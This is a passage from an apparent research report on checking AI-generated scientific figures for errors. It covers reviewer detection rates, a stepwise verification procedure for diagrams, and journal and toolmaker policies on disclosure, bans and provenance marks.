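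Radiologists did somewhat better with chest X-rays. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (2026), they recognised 45.0% of the synthetic images and correctly accepted 92.4% of the real ones. The 7.6% false alarm rate matters when fakes are rare. If one X-ray in a hundred were fake, about 17 of every 18 that the radiologists flagged would be genuine. Microscopy may be harder. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (2026) cites a blind survey of 250 scientists in which the experts were right between 40% and 51% of the time.

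More experience doesn't necessarily help reviewers spot AI-generated images. In *When expertise fails* (2026), 31 dermatologists looked at four pictures of vitiligo, a disease that causes pale patches on the skin, without knowing that one was AI-generated. Trainees identified the generated picture more often than senior dermatologists did. Once the researchers revealed the answer, the senior dermatologists could name specific biological inconsistencies in the picture, while the trainees mostly described a general impression. The senior dermatologists may have had the relevant knowledge without thinking to apply it, or they may have found faults because they now expected some. One generated picture isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

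In all of these experiments, participants judged whether an image was real. They had no source to check it against, so the experiments didn't test human review as defined here. Someone who can't tell whether a person or a program drew a pathway diagram can still read in the paper that PTEN inhibits the signal and notice that the diagram shows the opposite.

The source for an evidence image is the original observation. Studying a forged blot alone may reveal nothing, but comparing it with the full, uncropped original could expose a reversed trend in seconds. Luo and colleagues therefore want journals to demand the original images. Without them, reviewers cannot act on even well-founded suspicions. In a comment reprinted in The Week's *How AI-generated images are threatening science*, Bik said she sees many papers with western blots that "do not look real", but that looking odd "isn't enough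 evidence to write to an editor".

It therefore matters who does the review, because authors have the data and original images as well as the text, while peer reviewers often don't have the data. The text is enough for peer reviewers to check most explanatory images. But in *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* (2025), the journal's editors concede that when AI has helped analyse a very large dataset, reviewers may miss even errors that change a paper's whole message, and can only trust that the authors did the work. A faulty plot based on such an analysis might pass every check a reviewer can make.

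### Errors planted in manuscripts

Two older trials came closer to testing whether people can find wrong content. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that the BMJ had accepted. They sent it to 420 reviewers and received 221 reports. On average, the reviewers commented on two of the eight weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports significantly changed that number.

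In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors. Some reviewers received training between the first paper and the second. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training had only a slight effect.

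At the detection rate for the first paper, one reviewer finds about 29% of the major errors. Two reviewers working independently would together find about half, and three would find 64%. The real gain from adding reviewers is probably smaller, because an error that one reviewer finds easily is likely to be easy for the others too.

These rates may understate what reviewers can do, because a reviewer who has already found two fatal flaws has little reason to list the other seven. But stopping early can't fully explain the low rates, since reviewers in the 2008 trial who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. The planted errors were also mostly faults of method, such as biased randomisation, and recognising them takes judgment about how a study should work. Checking whether an arrow in a diagram matches a sentence in the text is a narrower task and should be easier.

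The closest evidence on that narrower question comes from studies with a different main purpose. The 85% agreement between Yuan and colleagues' raters is respectable for a single relation. But if disagreements occurred independently at that rate, two raters would agree on all the relations in a ten-relation figure only about one time in five. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because both raters can miss the same detail.

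Authors checking figures for their own papers can also notice when a generator spoils part of one, as some did in Wu and colleagues' study. The study cannot show how many such changes the participants missed. To find out, researchers would need to plant known errors in figures of authors' own methods, then count the errors the authors catch and the correct elements they wrongly object to.

### Polish, fatigue and misplaced trust

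*The problem of weak AI-generated graphical abstracts* (Sachinidis, Albrecht and Hengstler, 2026), by three scientists who edit *EXCLI Journal*, reports a growing number of submissions whose graphical abstracts looked highly professional at first glance but whose scientific message was weak, unfocused or lost among decoration. Some of the abstracts contained obvious visual errors, and others included what the editors call "fantasy graphs", which resembled plots of data but had no data behind them. The editors asked some of their authors why an expert would overlook an error that seems obvious once somebody points it out.

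The authors were not careless scientists, and some of their manuscripts were excellent. In several frank conversations, authors explained that finishing a demanding paper had left them exhausted, and AI seemed like a quick way to do the last step. They often pasted in most or all of the manuscript and asked for a graphical abstract. The result looked so professional that they didn't examine it critically.

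This editorial covers one journal and gives no count of submissions or errors. The editors heard from authors whose abstracts had already disappointed them. The editorial is still useful because it describes how the lapse happens from the author's side, which retraction notices rarely do.

Part of the explanation is that polish used to be a reasonable sign of care. When a person drew every arrow in a diagram by hand, a carefully finished figure suggested that they had spent hours on it and had probably thought about where the arrows should go. An image generator can produce the same finish without that work. AIhub's *Anyone can fake a scientific image with AI* (2026), written by a researcher on public trust, argues more broadly that the tools scientists have long used to establish visual credibility are becoming less effective.

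Fatigue makes the problem worse, because authors usually make a graphical abstract last, when they have read their own text many times and want to submit it. By then they also know what the figure is supposed to show, so they may look at an arrow that ends at the wrong box and see the intended connection, just as writers read past a missing word in their own sentences. Knowing the source, which the third premise relies on, can therefore hinder reviewers who only look at the picture and ask whether it seems right.

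*Automation bias* is people's tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output and overlook problems it doesn't flag. Drawing systems with a built-in critic may encourage this. An author who knows that PaperBanana's Critic has approved a figure may check the arrows less carefully, even though the Critic's approval is least reliable there.

People can also trust one another too much. Dai left the rat figure to the publisher, and Frontiers had an integrity team, a handling editor and two reviewers, any of whom might have stopped it. The more people who could catch an error, the easier it is for each to assume that someone else has checked.

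### Cost, ritual and better software

People generate figures largely to save time, and checking them uses up some of the time saved. At 15 seconds per element, a figure with forty elements takes ten minutes to check, which is less time than most people would need to draw it themselves. Each revision needs another check because it can undo earlier corrections, and an editor has to repeat the work for every submission. Authors can save some of this time by leaving the detailed comparison until the design is settled, provided they check the version they submit.

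Journals can also give reviewers fewer figures to check by no longer asking for ones that nobody needs. Sachinidis and colleagues suspect that compulsory graphical abstracts lead some authors to generate an elaborate picture just to meet the requirement. They now think that graphical abstracts shouldn't be mandatory for every paper, and invite authors whose work doesn't suit one to explain the omission in a few sentences.

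There is strong evidence that people miss errors, but review can still be worthwhile. Suppose each figure has 40 independent elements that are each 99% reliable, so about one figure in three contains an error. If authors find and correct half of the faulty figures, the share falls to one in six, which is still too many but a large improvement for ten minutes' work. If software then caught half of the remaining faulty figures, one figure in twelve would still contain an error. This last estimate assumes that people and software miss different errors, but they may miss the same ones, because fine details such as the exact end of an arrow are hard for both.

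Human review is imperfect, and it does harm if others stop checking a figure because someone has reviewed it. Readers may trust a reviewed figure more than the review justifies. It is sensible to treat the review as one reason for confidence in the figure, but not as a guarantee that it is correct.

The complaint that review turns into a ritual is harder to answer. In both the Frontiers and PNAS cases, the journals' rules made authors responsible for checking what a model had produced, and the authors didn't do it. Adding a box marked "I have verified all figures" would probably have changed nothing, since ticking it takes no more effort than ignoring the rule. A requirement works better if meeting it involves doing the check. An author who has to list the passage that supports each arrow will find it hard to miss an unsupported one, and an editor can check a few of the entries.

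Someone also has to act on what a reviewer finds. Frontiers would have kept the rat figure from being published, even without more careful review, if it had refused to publish any figure with an unresolved reviewer objection.

The last objection is that software may soon make human review unnecessary. Models missed most of the contradictions in the 31 manuscripts described earlier, but this doesn't show that people are better overall. The collection includes only contradictions that people had found, so it leaves out any errors that a model would have caught and people missed. The second premise could also become false for some kinds of figure as models improve, and software doesn't get tired at the end of a long project.

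If an automated checker reliably found more errors than careful authors do, there would be little practical reason for a person to trace every arrow. The fourth premise would still hold, but it would require less of the author. Engineers take responsibility for bridges without recalculating every load by hand because they have good reason to trust the software that did the calculations. Authors could take responsibility for diagrams in the same way if they had a checker with a known, low error rate on similar diagrams. No current arrow checker has been shown to have one.

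When an image is submitted as evidence of an experiment, a checker that sees only the image cannot establish that the experiment took place. Someone with access to the original record has to confirm where the image came from, no matter how good software becomes at reading images.

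## What should be checked before publication?

Researchers have published several procedures for checking generated figures, and combining them gives a check with six steps:

1. List the entities, relations, values and conventions that the source requires, before looking at the image.
2. Compare every label with the list.
3. Find each listed relation in the image, and check both ends of its arrow, its direction and its type.
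4. Check counts and values.
5. Work backwards from the image, finding a basis in the source for everything in it.
6. Repeat the comparison after every edit.

The order of these checks is an inference, not a published recommendation. Labels come early because they are quick to check and because a reviewer cannot tell where an arrow leads if the box it points to is mislabeled.

The list is the first step of the workflow that Wang, Song and colleagues propose for biomedical images. Before anyone generates a picture, somebody writes down the structures and relationships that must be correct. An author who starts from the picture may treat its contents as the list and never notice what is missing. The list can use the format of Chen's specifications for SciDraw-Bench. Those have no entry for numbers, so the recommendation to include values is this report's inference. So is the recommendation to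 note the passage that supports each item, although there is something similar in the dataset behind *SciGen-Verifier* (2026), a model for checking scientific images. For each correct image, that dataset includes an explanation that matches what is visible to the wording of the request.

*AI-Generated Figures in Academic Publishing* (Chen, 2026) recommends checking that all text in a figure is spelled correctly and legible at print resolution. These guidelines also promote SciDraw, the service that later won Chen's benchmark pilot, but the check works with any product. It also seems worth comparing technical names character by character, given errors such as "PI3P" for "PI3K".

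The standard for arrows comes partly from *Paper2Figure* (2026), which describes a system for drawing papers' figures. On its grading scale, a diagram gets top marks for relations only if it shows all the key ones, with unambiguous directions and no dangling ends. Chen's benchmark also covers the type of relation, such as inhibition or activation. For mechanism diagrams, Wang, Song and colleagues also require the right compartments and "causal qualification". A protein that belongs in the nucleus shouldn't appear in the membrane, and a possible effect shouldn't look like an established one.

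Chen's guidelines call for checking anything derived from data against the data itself. Repeated objects, such as the layers of a network, should also be counted, though this recommendation is an inference from how badly generators handle larger numbers.

Checking a figure against a list of expected elements won't reliably find an invented box, because the box isn't on the list. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted scientific figure design in international publishing*, Ahiri (2026) recommends working backward from the figure by validating every visible element against the source material. A reviewer can print the figure and cross out each element after finding its basis in the source. Any elements that remain are either decorative or unsupported.

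The last step is an inference from Wu and colleagues' finding that revisions can undo earlier corrections. Wang, Song and colleagues have a qualified reviewer check the figure before somebody corrects it in a graphics program. Unless the final approval includes another full check, a mistake made during the correction could reach print. If the figure is code or SVG, the author can reasonably shorten that check by comparing the old and new files to see which elements changed, then concentrating on those and whatever connects to them.

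### Checking the PI3K/AKT/mTOR figure

The faulty pathway figure described earlier has seven correctly spelled names, but it shows PTEN activating PIP3, omits the arrow from mTORC1 to S6K1, and includes an unsupported arrow from AKT to S6K1. The table shows which checks expose each error.

| Check | Inverted PTEN relation | Missing arrow from mTORC1 | Invented arrow from AKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | No | No | No |
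| Ends of each listed arrow | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Direction of each listed arrow | No | Already found | No |
| Type of each listed arrow | Yes | Already found | No |
| Number of arrows | No | No | No |
| Working backwards | Yes | No | Yes |

Checking only the ends and direction of the PTEN arrow would miss its error, because it correctly runs from PTEN to PIP3 but has the wrong arrowhead. Counting the arrows would not reveal that one relation is missing and another is invented, because the source and the figure both have six.

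An author who looks for the arrow from mTORC1 to S6K1 will find it missing, and may then notice an arrow from AKT to S6K1 instead. The author is likely to notice the wrong arrow in such a small figure, but less likely to in one with forty elements. Working backwards makes finding it depend much less on luck.

The whole check involves 19 comparisons, covering seven labels, six relations from the list and six arrows in the image. At 15 seconds each, they would take just under five minutes, plus the time to write the list.

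The result depends on the source used for the list. Chen's benchmark task for the same pathway also requires PIP2 and 4E-BP1, so this figure would have two more omissions by that standard. *Role of m6A modification in regulating the PI3K/AKT signaling pathway in cancer* includes an overview of the pathway that puts another protein, PDK1, between PIP3 and AKT. The overview's caption also names "RKT" among the families that activate the pathway, presumably a misprint for RTK. An author who copied the labels from that caption would be checking the figure against a mistake. Unfamiliar names are therefore worth looking up in a reference work while writing the list, although this too is an inference.

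### Making the figure easier to check

Plotting data with code removes much of the checking. Marc-Oliver Gewaltig, co-founder of the academic-writing consultancy Thesify, suggests in an article reprinted by Dementia Researcher that researchers plot their data themselves before asking AI to improve the appearance. They then know what the figure should look like. Having the AI edit the plotting code is safer than having it redraw the picture, because the code can still read its values from the data file. If an image model redraws the plot, researchers need to check every value again.

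Some authors let AI draw only the parts of a figure that carry little information. For *Gut Microbiomes of Rainbow Trout and Atlantic Salmon*, the authors used AI tools to help prepare pictures of fish and intestines, but designed and verified the labels, arrows and relationships themselves. For *Bacterial Biofilm and Titanium Implants*, the authors generated the figures with Gemini and DALL-E 3, then corrected them by hand where necessary. The fish paper's method seems safer because nobody has to search a finished picture for arrows that AI got wrong. But both accounts come from the authors themselves, and neither paper reports how many errors remained.

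Finishing the figure in an editable format also helps. Wang, Song and colleagues recommend making the final corrections in professional graphics software. In a small test by Sun and colleagues, five people compared 30 edits made by an agent that changes SVG code with the same edits made by GPT-Image-2. They preferred the agent's version 59% of the time for following instructions and 54% for appearance. The advantage is modest, but an SVG file also lets the author fix a remaining mistake without regenerating the image.

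An older method is to repair part of a picture with an image model. In *Can artificial intelligence help for scientific illustration?*, Klug and Pietsch (2024) selected faulty areas of an ultrasound illustration and had Stable Diffusion repaint them. They found such corrections easy but noted that authors sometimes have to finish them in ordinary editing software. Repainting generates new content, so the repaired area needs to be checked again.

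### Keeping prompts and drafts

Wang, Song and colleagues recommend recording the model and version, the date, the complete prompt, the number of attempts, how the author chose among the resulting images, and any later edits. The number of attempts matters because one good figure picked from fifty can make a generator look more reliable than it is. Chen's guidelines also include saving the original output at full resolution, because the same prompt can produce a different image each time and companies often update their models.

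Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* suggests keeping logs, prompts, outputs and annotated drafts, which editors may request. The titanium implant review goes further by publishing its prompts.

Although these records don't show that a figure is correct, they can help an author tell whether an error was already in the prompt or first appeared in the picture, which determines what needs fixing. An editor would probably find the completed list of relations, with a supporting passage for each, more useful than the prompts, though none of the three sources specifically recommends keeping that list.

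### A second person and a list of suspects

Chen's guidelines recommend that a co-author independently verify every generated figure. Two experts in the relevant field independently reviewed each example in the SciGen-Verifier dataset. They checked the verdict on the image, the explanation and any proposed correction, and the researchers discarded examples with ambiguities that nobody could resolve. An author can likewise remove or redraw an unclear arrow, even if nobody can prove it wrong.

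The second checker should preferably be someone who did not make the figure, since its maker may see the arrow they intended instead of the one in the image. The second checker should probably also get the source and the image but not the first checker's verdict. This last recommendation is an inference from people's tendency to defer to earlier approval.

Software can help by listing suspected errors. *Towards Characterizing Scientific Image Utility and Upgradability* (2026) includes a suitable prompt for having a model locate and describe an error, or report that it found none. A reply such as "arrow below AKT: ends at the wrong box" takes seconds to verify. But the prompt is for finding errors in the figure alone, so to check faithfulness, an author would also need to supply the source or the list of relations.

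An AI model's reply that an image has no errors shouldn't count as approval. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks* (2026), a model read diagrams of queues and turned them into working simulations. It made most of its errors when describing the image, and the most common involved routes and numerical settings. It misread where lines pointed in three hand-drawn networks that looped back to earlier points. But it read one computer-drawn network with several loops correctly in all 50 runs, so clear drawing may matter as much as complexity.

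Software can also draft a list of the arrows in an image for a person to correct. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested their diagram reader, trained annotators edited its output in this way instead of starting from scratch. This saves effort, but the person still has to look for arrows that the software missed.

### Checklists for particular fields

The most detailed recent checklist for a single field is for anatomy. Sharma, Singh and Mahgoub (2026), in *Terminologia Anatomica Compliance in Generative Artificial Intelligence Outputs*, based it on the second edition of *Terminologia Anatomica* (TA2), the international standard for anatomical names. It has four steps:

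| Step | When the step is complete |
|---|---|
| Classify the material and its risk | It has a low, moderate or high rating |
| Check every anatomical name | The checker has confirmed or explained each name and removed uncertain ones |
| Check the anatomy and sources | A qualified person can trace each structure or claim to an authoritative source |
| Document responsibility | A named person has approved the final version, with any required disclosure |

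For images, the third step is to check that each structure is present, in the right position and on the correct side of the body. This step also covers connections, branching, proportions, labels and normal variations that matter in medicine. Names and structures need separate checks because a badly drawn organ can still have a standard name. A well-drawn one can also have a non-standard name, such as the familiar "Fallopian tube" instead of TA2's "uterine tube".

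Names can be checked in TA2, which is free to search online. Copying them from published papers isn't enough. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 75% of 16 anatomy journal editors knew TA2's recommendation about structures named after people, but only half reported following it.

How much checking an image needs depends on the consequences of an error. For a private sketch, it is enough for a knowledgeable user to look it over. A labelled diagram for students needs an expert to check every label and claim. A journal figure needs a complete, traceable check, preferably with a second qualified reviewer.

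Sharma and colleagues also cite one of the few counts of errors in published figures. Zhang and Soares searched 4,734 manuscripts from selected journals and found 37 articles that depicted facial anatomy. Four of these contained a total of 12 AI-generated figures, all with gross inaccuracies. This sample is too small to give a general error rate, but it shows that checking before publication failed repeatedly in one field.

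*Governing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Anatomy Education* (Mahgoub, Singh and Mahgoub, 2026) presents a broader framework, which two of the checklist's creators helped write. It draws on 71 sources and covers material from body donors and student assessment as well as image accuracy. The anatomical checklist is meant to work within this framework, but nobody has tested whether the combination helps.

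No one has shown that the checklist reduces errors. Sharma and colleagues state that its reliability, usability and effect on errors still need testing. Ahiri applies his framework to a figure about protein crystallography, but presents this as an illustration, not an experiment. Chen's quality-control list is also untested, and it has only one question on whether all labels, annotations and spatial relationships are correct, so a tired author could answer yes without checking each arrow. The six-step check has the advantage of requiring a separate answer for each element, but it is no better tested.

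### What authors, reviewers and editors can know

It makes sense to divide the work by what each person can see. The division in the table is mostly an inference, because the published proposals focus on what authors should do.

| Person | What they have | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Full source, data, original images and drafts | Everything, including whether an evidence image is genuine |
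| Peer reviewer | Manuscript and knowledge of the field | Whether an explanatory image matches the text and established facts |
| Editor | Reviewers' reports and the power to request records | Whether somebody did the check and resolved every objection |

Only authors have all the material, so they have to do the full comparison. Reviewers in Luo and colleagues' experiment did no better than chance at recognising forged evidence images, so a reviewer with doubts should request the original rather than study the image longer.

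Reviewers may also be unable to use AI tools. Elsevier tells them not to upload any part of a manuscript to one, because this may breach the authors' confidentiality. Authors are therefore better placed to use a tool to list suspected errors before submission, provided that its terms protect their unpublished work.

Sharma and colleagues recommend that editors and reviewers judge terminology, structures, sources and disclosure separately, so that they don't accept a bad picture because its caption is good. An editor without specialist knowledge can choose three arrows at random and look up the passages the author listed for them. The editor can also tell reviewers in the invitation that the review covers the figures. One reviewer of the Frontiers rat article had assumed that the figures were the publisher's responsibility.

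### When to redraw or omit a figure

There is little evidence on how much time AI image generation saves once checking is included. Gewaltig estimates that improving the look of plots once took days and now takes minutes, and he recommends spending the time saved on validation. But his estimate is one consultant's impression, and it concerns plots that the researcher has already made. Wang, Song and colleagues list reviewers' time among the main drawbacks of combining human and AI work, but they do not measure it.

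Using an image model to generate a simple diagram may not save any time. Someone who has already listed seven names and six relations can type the names into boxes and connect them in presentation software. The figure still needs a check, but its labels will be editable text and its arrows will be easy to move. Redrawing a generated figure this way also makes sense when the model keeps repeating a mistake despite a clear instruction, or when each correction damages another part of the figure.

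Sachinidis and colleagues report that many researchers still draw figures by hand or combine their own design with a few AI-generated elements. In the editors' experience, a simple figure with a clear idea is often far more effective than a spectacular one that obscures the science.

Sometimes it's better to have no figure. Sachinidis and colleagues worry that graphical abstracts can turn a careful discussion into a simple story with "artificial certainty". If a paper's main result is that A may influence B under some conditions, and a drawing can't show those conditions clearly, a sentence will serve readers better. It's also better to leave out an image when nobody on the team knows enough to check part of it. Sharma and colleagues advise against using material in publications or clinical guidance if nobody can verify it independently.

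## What do publishers and toolmakers require?

A journal may refuse to print a generated figure even if the author has checked every arrow in it. Publishers control generated images in three main ways: banning them with exceptions, allowing them if authors disclose the use of AI, or making authors responsible for checking them. Most combine at least two of these, and many are more lenient about images that explain than about images used as evidence.

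The table compares the rules of eight publishers in late 2026. The entries for Elsevier and Springer Nature come from their own pages, *Generative AI policies for journals* and *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers*. Most of the others come from two comparisons, BioRender's *Navigating AI for Scientific Figures*, updated in October, and Manusights' *Journal AI Policies in 2026*, checked in November. Both companies have a commercial interest. BioRender makes illustration software that Elsevier recommends by name, and Manusights sells pre-submission manuscript checks.

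| Publisher | Explanatory images | Evidence images |
|---|---|---|
| Science journals | Banned without an editor's prior permission | Also needed permission under the 2023 guidelines |
| JAMA Network | Clinical illustrations banned outside disclosed research methods | Clinical images banned outside disclosed research methods |
| Springer Nature | Unclear | No generating or altering experimental images without the publisher's approval |
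| Elsevier | Allowed with disclosure, but no general-purpose generators for graphical abstracts | Banned outside research methods |
| Cell Press | Much the same as Elsevier | Banned |
| PNAS | Allowed if the legend describes the use of AI | Banned |
| PLOS | Allowed with disclosure and an account of how authors checked the output | No fabricated or misrepresented data |
| IEEE | Allowed with disclosure | No separate rule for images, but authors must label AI-simulated data |

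The exception for research methods covers work such as a study of a program that reads X-rays.

Some publishers have separate rules for plots. Elsevier allows AI to help with a plot only if the plot comes directly from the data through reproducible methods, which favours plotting code over image models. JAMA also allows AI-generated plots of research data if the legend gives the software's name and version, but the summaries of its rules don't include a reproducibility condition.

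These rules change quickly. BioRender found in April 2026 that Cell Press banned all AI-generated images, but by October the publisher allowed explanatory ones. PNAS had restricted AI figures unless the software was the subject of the paper, but Manusights reported in November that the journal now allows some illustrative images. JAMA became stricter in August, when it prohibited several uses of AI, including clinical images, that it had previously discouraged or left ambiguous, according to Editage's *2026 AI Guidelines from JAMA* (2026).

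Springer Nature's position is the hardest to work out. In early 2026 its page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* banned generated images, with three exceptions: images from agencies under contract, images in articles about AI, and images from tools built on scientific data that people can attribute and verify. In August, *Springer Nature Journal Policies* (2026) introduced a system that sorts uses of AI into green, amber and red by risk. It lists only photorealistic images, or deepfakes, as forbidden. BioRender concludes that the new system has replaced the ban and that authors can use generated schematics with oversight and disclosure.

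But according to its current guidance page, the publisher still generally does not allow generative AI images, including scientific diagrams. An author who wants to submit a generated pathway diagram to a Springer Nature journal should ask the editor first and keep the reply.

Springer Nature's image policy also does not cover flow charts and simple graphs that contain no pictures. The policy applies to a generated cartoon of a cell but not to a generated chart of boxes and arrows, although an arrow can point to the wrong place in either. This distinction makes more sense as a precaution about copyright than about accuracy. The earlier page mentioned research integrity, but its stated reason for refusing generated images was unresolved legal issues.

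Elsevier's rule on graphical abstracts also has more to do with licensing than with accuracy. The publisher tells authors to use dedicated illustration tools, such as BioRender or Mind the Graph, because these have clear terms for using copyrighted material. But a specialised service can run on a general-purpose Google model, as in Chen's guidelines, where a sample record of how an author made a figure reads "SciDraw, Gemini 2.5 Flash backend". Elsevier doesn't explain whether such a service counts as a dedicated illustration tool.

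### What a ban can prevent

A ban on generated explanatory images would, if every author obeyed it, keep out every kind of error that image generators make, from garbled labels to inverted relations. It would also keep out accurate generated figures, and it wouldn't prevent mistakes in figures drawn by hand. A ban on generated evidence images has no comparable drawback, because even accurate-looking ones are worthless as evidence.

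Reviewers and detection software both do badly at recognising generated figures, and Hu and colleagues conclude that detecting them is still a largely unsolved problem. Publishers therefore need access to the original records to enforce a ban on fake evidence. JAMA requires authors who adjust the brightness or background of a clinical image to keep the unedited version for review, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026). Elsevier may ask for the unprocessed images behind a data visualisation.

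A schematic has no equivalent record, since a finished diagram looks much the same whether a person or a model arranged the boxes. An editor could ask for the working file, but an author can trace a generated picture and submit the tracing. A ban on generated explanatory images therefore depends almost entirely on authors' honesty.

A ban also most affects researchers who can't draw and can't pay somebody who can. Chen argues that drawing good figures has long been a barrier for early-career researchers and teams with few design resources, and that generators could lower it. Anyone can make a simple flow chart in presentation software, so a ban matters little for such figures, but a labelled cross-section of an organ is much harder to make. Elsevier warns that free versions of illustration tools may not permit publication in journals, so the approved alternative to a generator may require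 a paid licence.

### Disclosure and concealment

Most publishers require authors to disclose AI use. Manusights read the policies of 50 publishers and found this requirement in 45. COPE asks authors to report which tool they used and how, for images as well as text. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, ICMJE also asks for the tool and its purpose. According to *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements*, the World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) has asked for the chatbot's name, version, model and source, and the structure and syntax of the queries.

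Disclosure doesn't correct errors by itself. The Frontiers rat article credited Midjourney for its figures, and the journal printed them anyway. But disclosure can help reviewers decide which figures to compare closely with the text. Language models found far more contradictions in the manuscripts described earlier when the request named the flawed figure, and people may also benefit from knowing where to look.

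The best place for a disclosure is the caption, because a reviewer studying a diagram is more likely to see it there. Elsevier requires authors to state the tool, its version and how they used it in the caption of each generated explanatory image. IEEE puts disclosure in the acknowledgments, where authors must identify the affected sections. The American Chemical Society requires a caption statement and bars AI images from table-of-contents graphics, which have no caption.

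Many authors apparently don't disclose their use of AI. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals and more than 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had adopted AI policies, mostly requiring disclosure. Use of AI writing tools had grown sharply, with no significant difference between journals with and without a policy. He and Bu analysed the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023, and only 76, about one in a thousand, explicitly disclosed AI use.

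These numbers concern writing, and authors may behave differently with figures. Some papers without a disclosure may also have followed the rules. Elsevier and JAMA exempt basic grammar and spelling checks, and Springer Nature's earlier policy exempted AI-assisted copy editing, so an author who used a chatbot only to polish sentences may have had nothing to declare. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) adds that disclosure is rising from a very low level, though He and Bu's analysis can't show that the policies caused the rise. Still, a rate of one in a thousand is too low for an editor to treat a missing disclosure as a sign that a person drew the figures.

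Some authors are reluctant to disclose AI use because they fear that editors will judge the paper more harshly, and others don't know how to write the statement, according to RheumNow. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) notes that authors also worry about how a disclosure frames their use of AI, and that publishers tend to treat disclosure as simple reporting when it is a demanding task.

A ban gives authors a stronger reason to hide that a figure was generated. If a journal allows generated diagrams, an author who discloses one risks a sceptical reviewer. Under a ban, an honest author has to redraw the figure or lose the publication, and hiding its origin carries little risk of detection. Some authors probably do hide generated figures for this reason, but there seem to be no measurements of how many.

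Cell Press and PNAS both relaxed their rules within a few months in 2026, so researchers could test this by anonymously surveying authors about papers submitted before and after the changes. If many of the earlier authors admitted to using a generator without permission, the old rules led authors to hide their use, but if few did, the bans worked better than their critics suppose.

### A duty to check the output

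Nearly every policy makes authors responsible for accuracy. Elsevier requires them to verify that the concepts in an image are accurate. The *AI Policy* of the academic publisher John Benjamins, updated on 26 November 2026, makes users responsible for thorough quality control. JAMA holds authors responsible for all content, "whether AI generated or assisted or produced solely by humans", as quoted in NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026). That scope is sensible because a misplaced arrow can mislead readers whether a person or an AI drew it.

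Of the three mechanisms, only verification directly targets wrong labels, counts and relations, and it still lets authors who can't draw use a generator. But authors can easily accept the duty to verify without carrying it out. Elsevier even offers a sample caption that ends "All elements were reviewed for accuracy and completeness."

PLOS comes closer to requiring a check. Authors must describe how they "evaluated the validity of the tool's outputs", according to the policy text in Enago's *PLOS AI Guidelines*, dated April 2026. PLOS revised its AI policy during the year, according to its *Research integrity and publication ethics*, but Manusights found in November that PLOS still asked authors how they had checked the output.

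The question is useful because some answers are obviously inadequate. An editor can't test "We reviewed the figure carefully." But "Two authors compared all six relations with the second paragraph of the methods section and corrected one arrow" describes a procedure, and the editor can repeat part of it in a minute. An author could invent the second answer, but that would be a specific false statement about the research. PLOS treats any breach of the policy as misrepresentation, for which it may reject or retract an article and notify the authors' institutions.

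PLOS's requirement will be no better than Elsevier's model caption if its editors accept the first kind of answer. PLOS also applies the same general rule to text, code and images, without telling authors to trace arrows or compare labels.

Conferences matter most for figures like PaperBanana's because much of machine-learning research appears there first. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites an analysis which found that the number of AI policies at computer science conferences grew between 2023 and 2025, and that the policies varied in leniency and sanctions. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, let authors use AI in 2026 as long as humans took responsibility, but prohibited reviewers from using language models. Reviewers therefore couldn't have a model list suspicious arrows, which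 left automated checking to the authors.

### Conditions in software licences

Some toolmakers want to impose their own conditions. Wu and colleagues plan to release PaperBanana-Interact under a licence that requires any academic publication using its images to disclose clearly that the system generated them and to include a section on the role of AI in the research. They write that this follows the practice of AutoFigure and AutoFigure-Edit. They also plan to state on the demonstration's main page that the tool is meant only to assist its users, and they label the figures the system made for their own paper.

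The second requirement is broader than most journals' rules. An author who used AI only to draw one diagram would have to write a whole section about it, which could push people towards a tool with fewer conditions. Neither requirement obliges anyone to check the figure. Wu and colleagues urge users to maintain rigorous human oversight, but they don't include it in the licence terms. In its ethical considerations, *SciFig* advises authors to verify that figures reflect their methods and reviewers not to assume that a polished figure is correct, but it doesn't make checking a condition of use either.

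Whoever owns the rights to the software would be mainly responsible for enforcing the licence. The owner could demand a correction or, in principle, sue for breach. But the owner would first have to notice the figure among millions of others and show which system made it, and a research group that owns the rights has little to gain from suing other researchers. A journal isn't a party to the licence, but its editors could ask authors to confirm that they complied with their tools' terms. Elsevier already expects authors to follow the tools' usage policies for data visualisations.

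The licence also wouldn't cover people who don't use the software. PaperBanana-Interact uses Google's models to write descriptions and draw pictures, and an author could send a similar description to the same image model directly. Google's terms would then apply, without the two conditions.

Toolmakers have much more control over what their software does. A drawing program could block export of a figure until the user had seen each arrow beside the passage that supports it. Some users would click through without reading, but the honest majority would find checking easier, and the program could save the list of arrows and passages for an editor. None of these licences requires such a check.

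### Marks that show where an image came from

Technical marks could make disclosure less dependent on honesty. C2PA, a standard developed by a coalition of technology and media companies, attaches signed data to a file. The data can record which program made an image and any later edits. OpenAI adds C2PA data to its generated images. Google's SynthID instead changes pixels in a pattern that people can't see but software can detect.

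Neither system tests whether the image is correct. If a model drew two versions of the PI3K/AKT/mTOR pathway, one with PTEN inhibiting the signal and one with PTEN activating it, both files would carry equally valid marks. A verified mark shows where an image came from, and a reader who took it as proof of accuracy would be misled.

The marks are also easy to lose in ordinary work. A screenshot doesn't carry the original file's C2PA data, and many programs drop it when they save or convert a picture. SynthID can survive some cropping and compression, but redrawing a diagram as editable shapes removes the watermark. Many open models add no mark. A missing mark therefore doesn't show that a person drew the figure.

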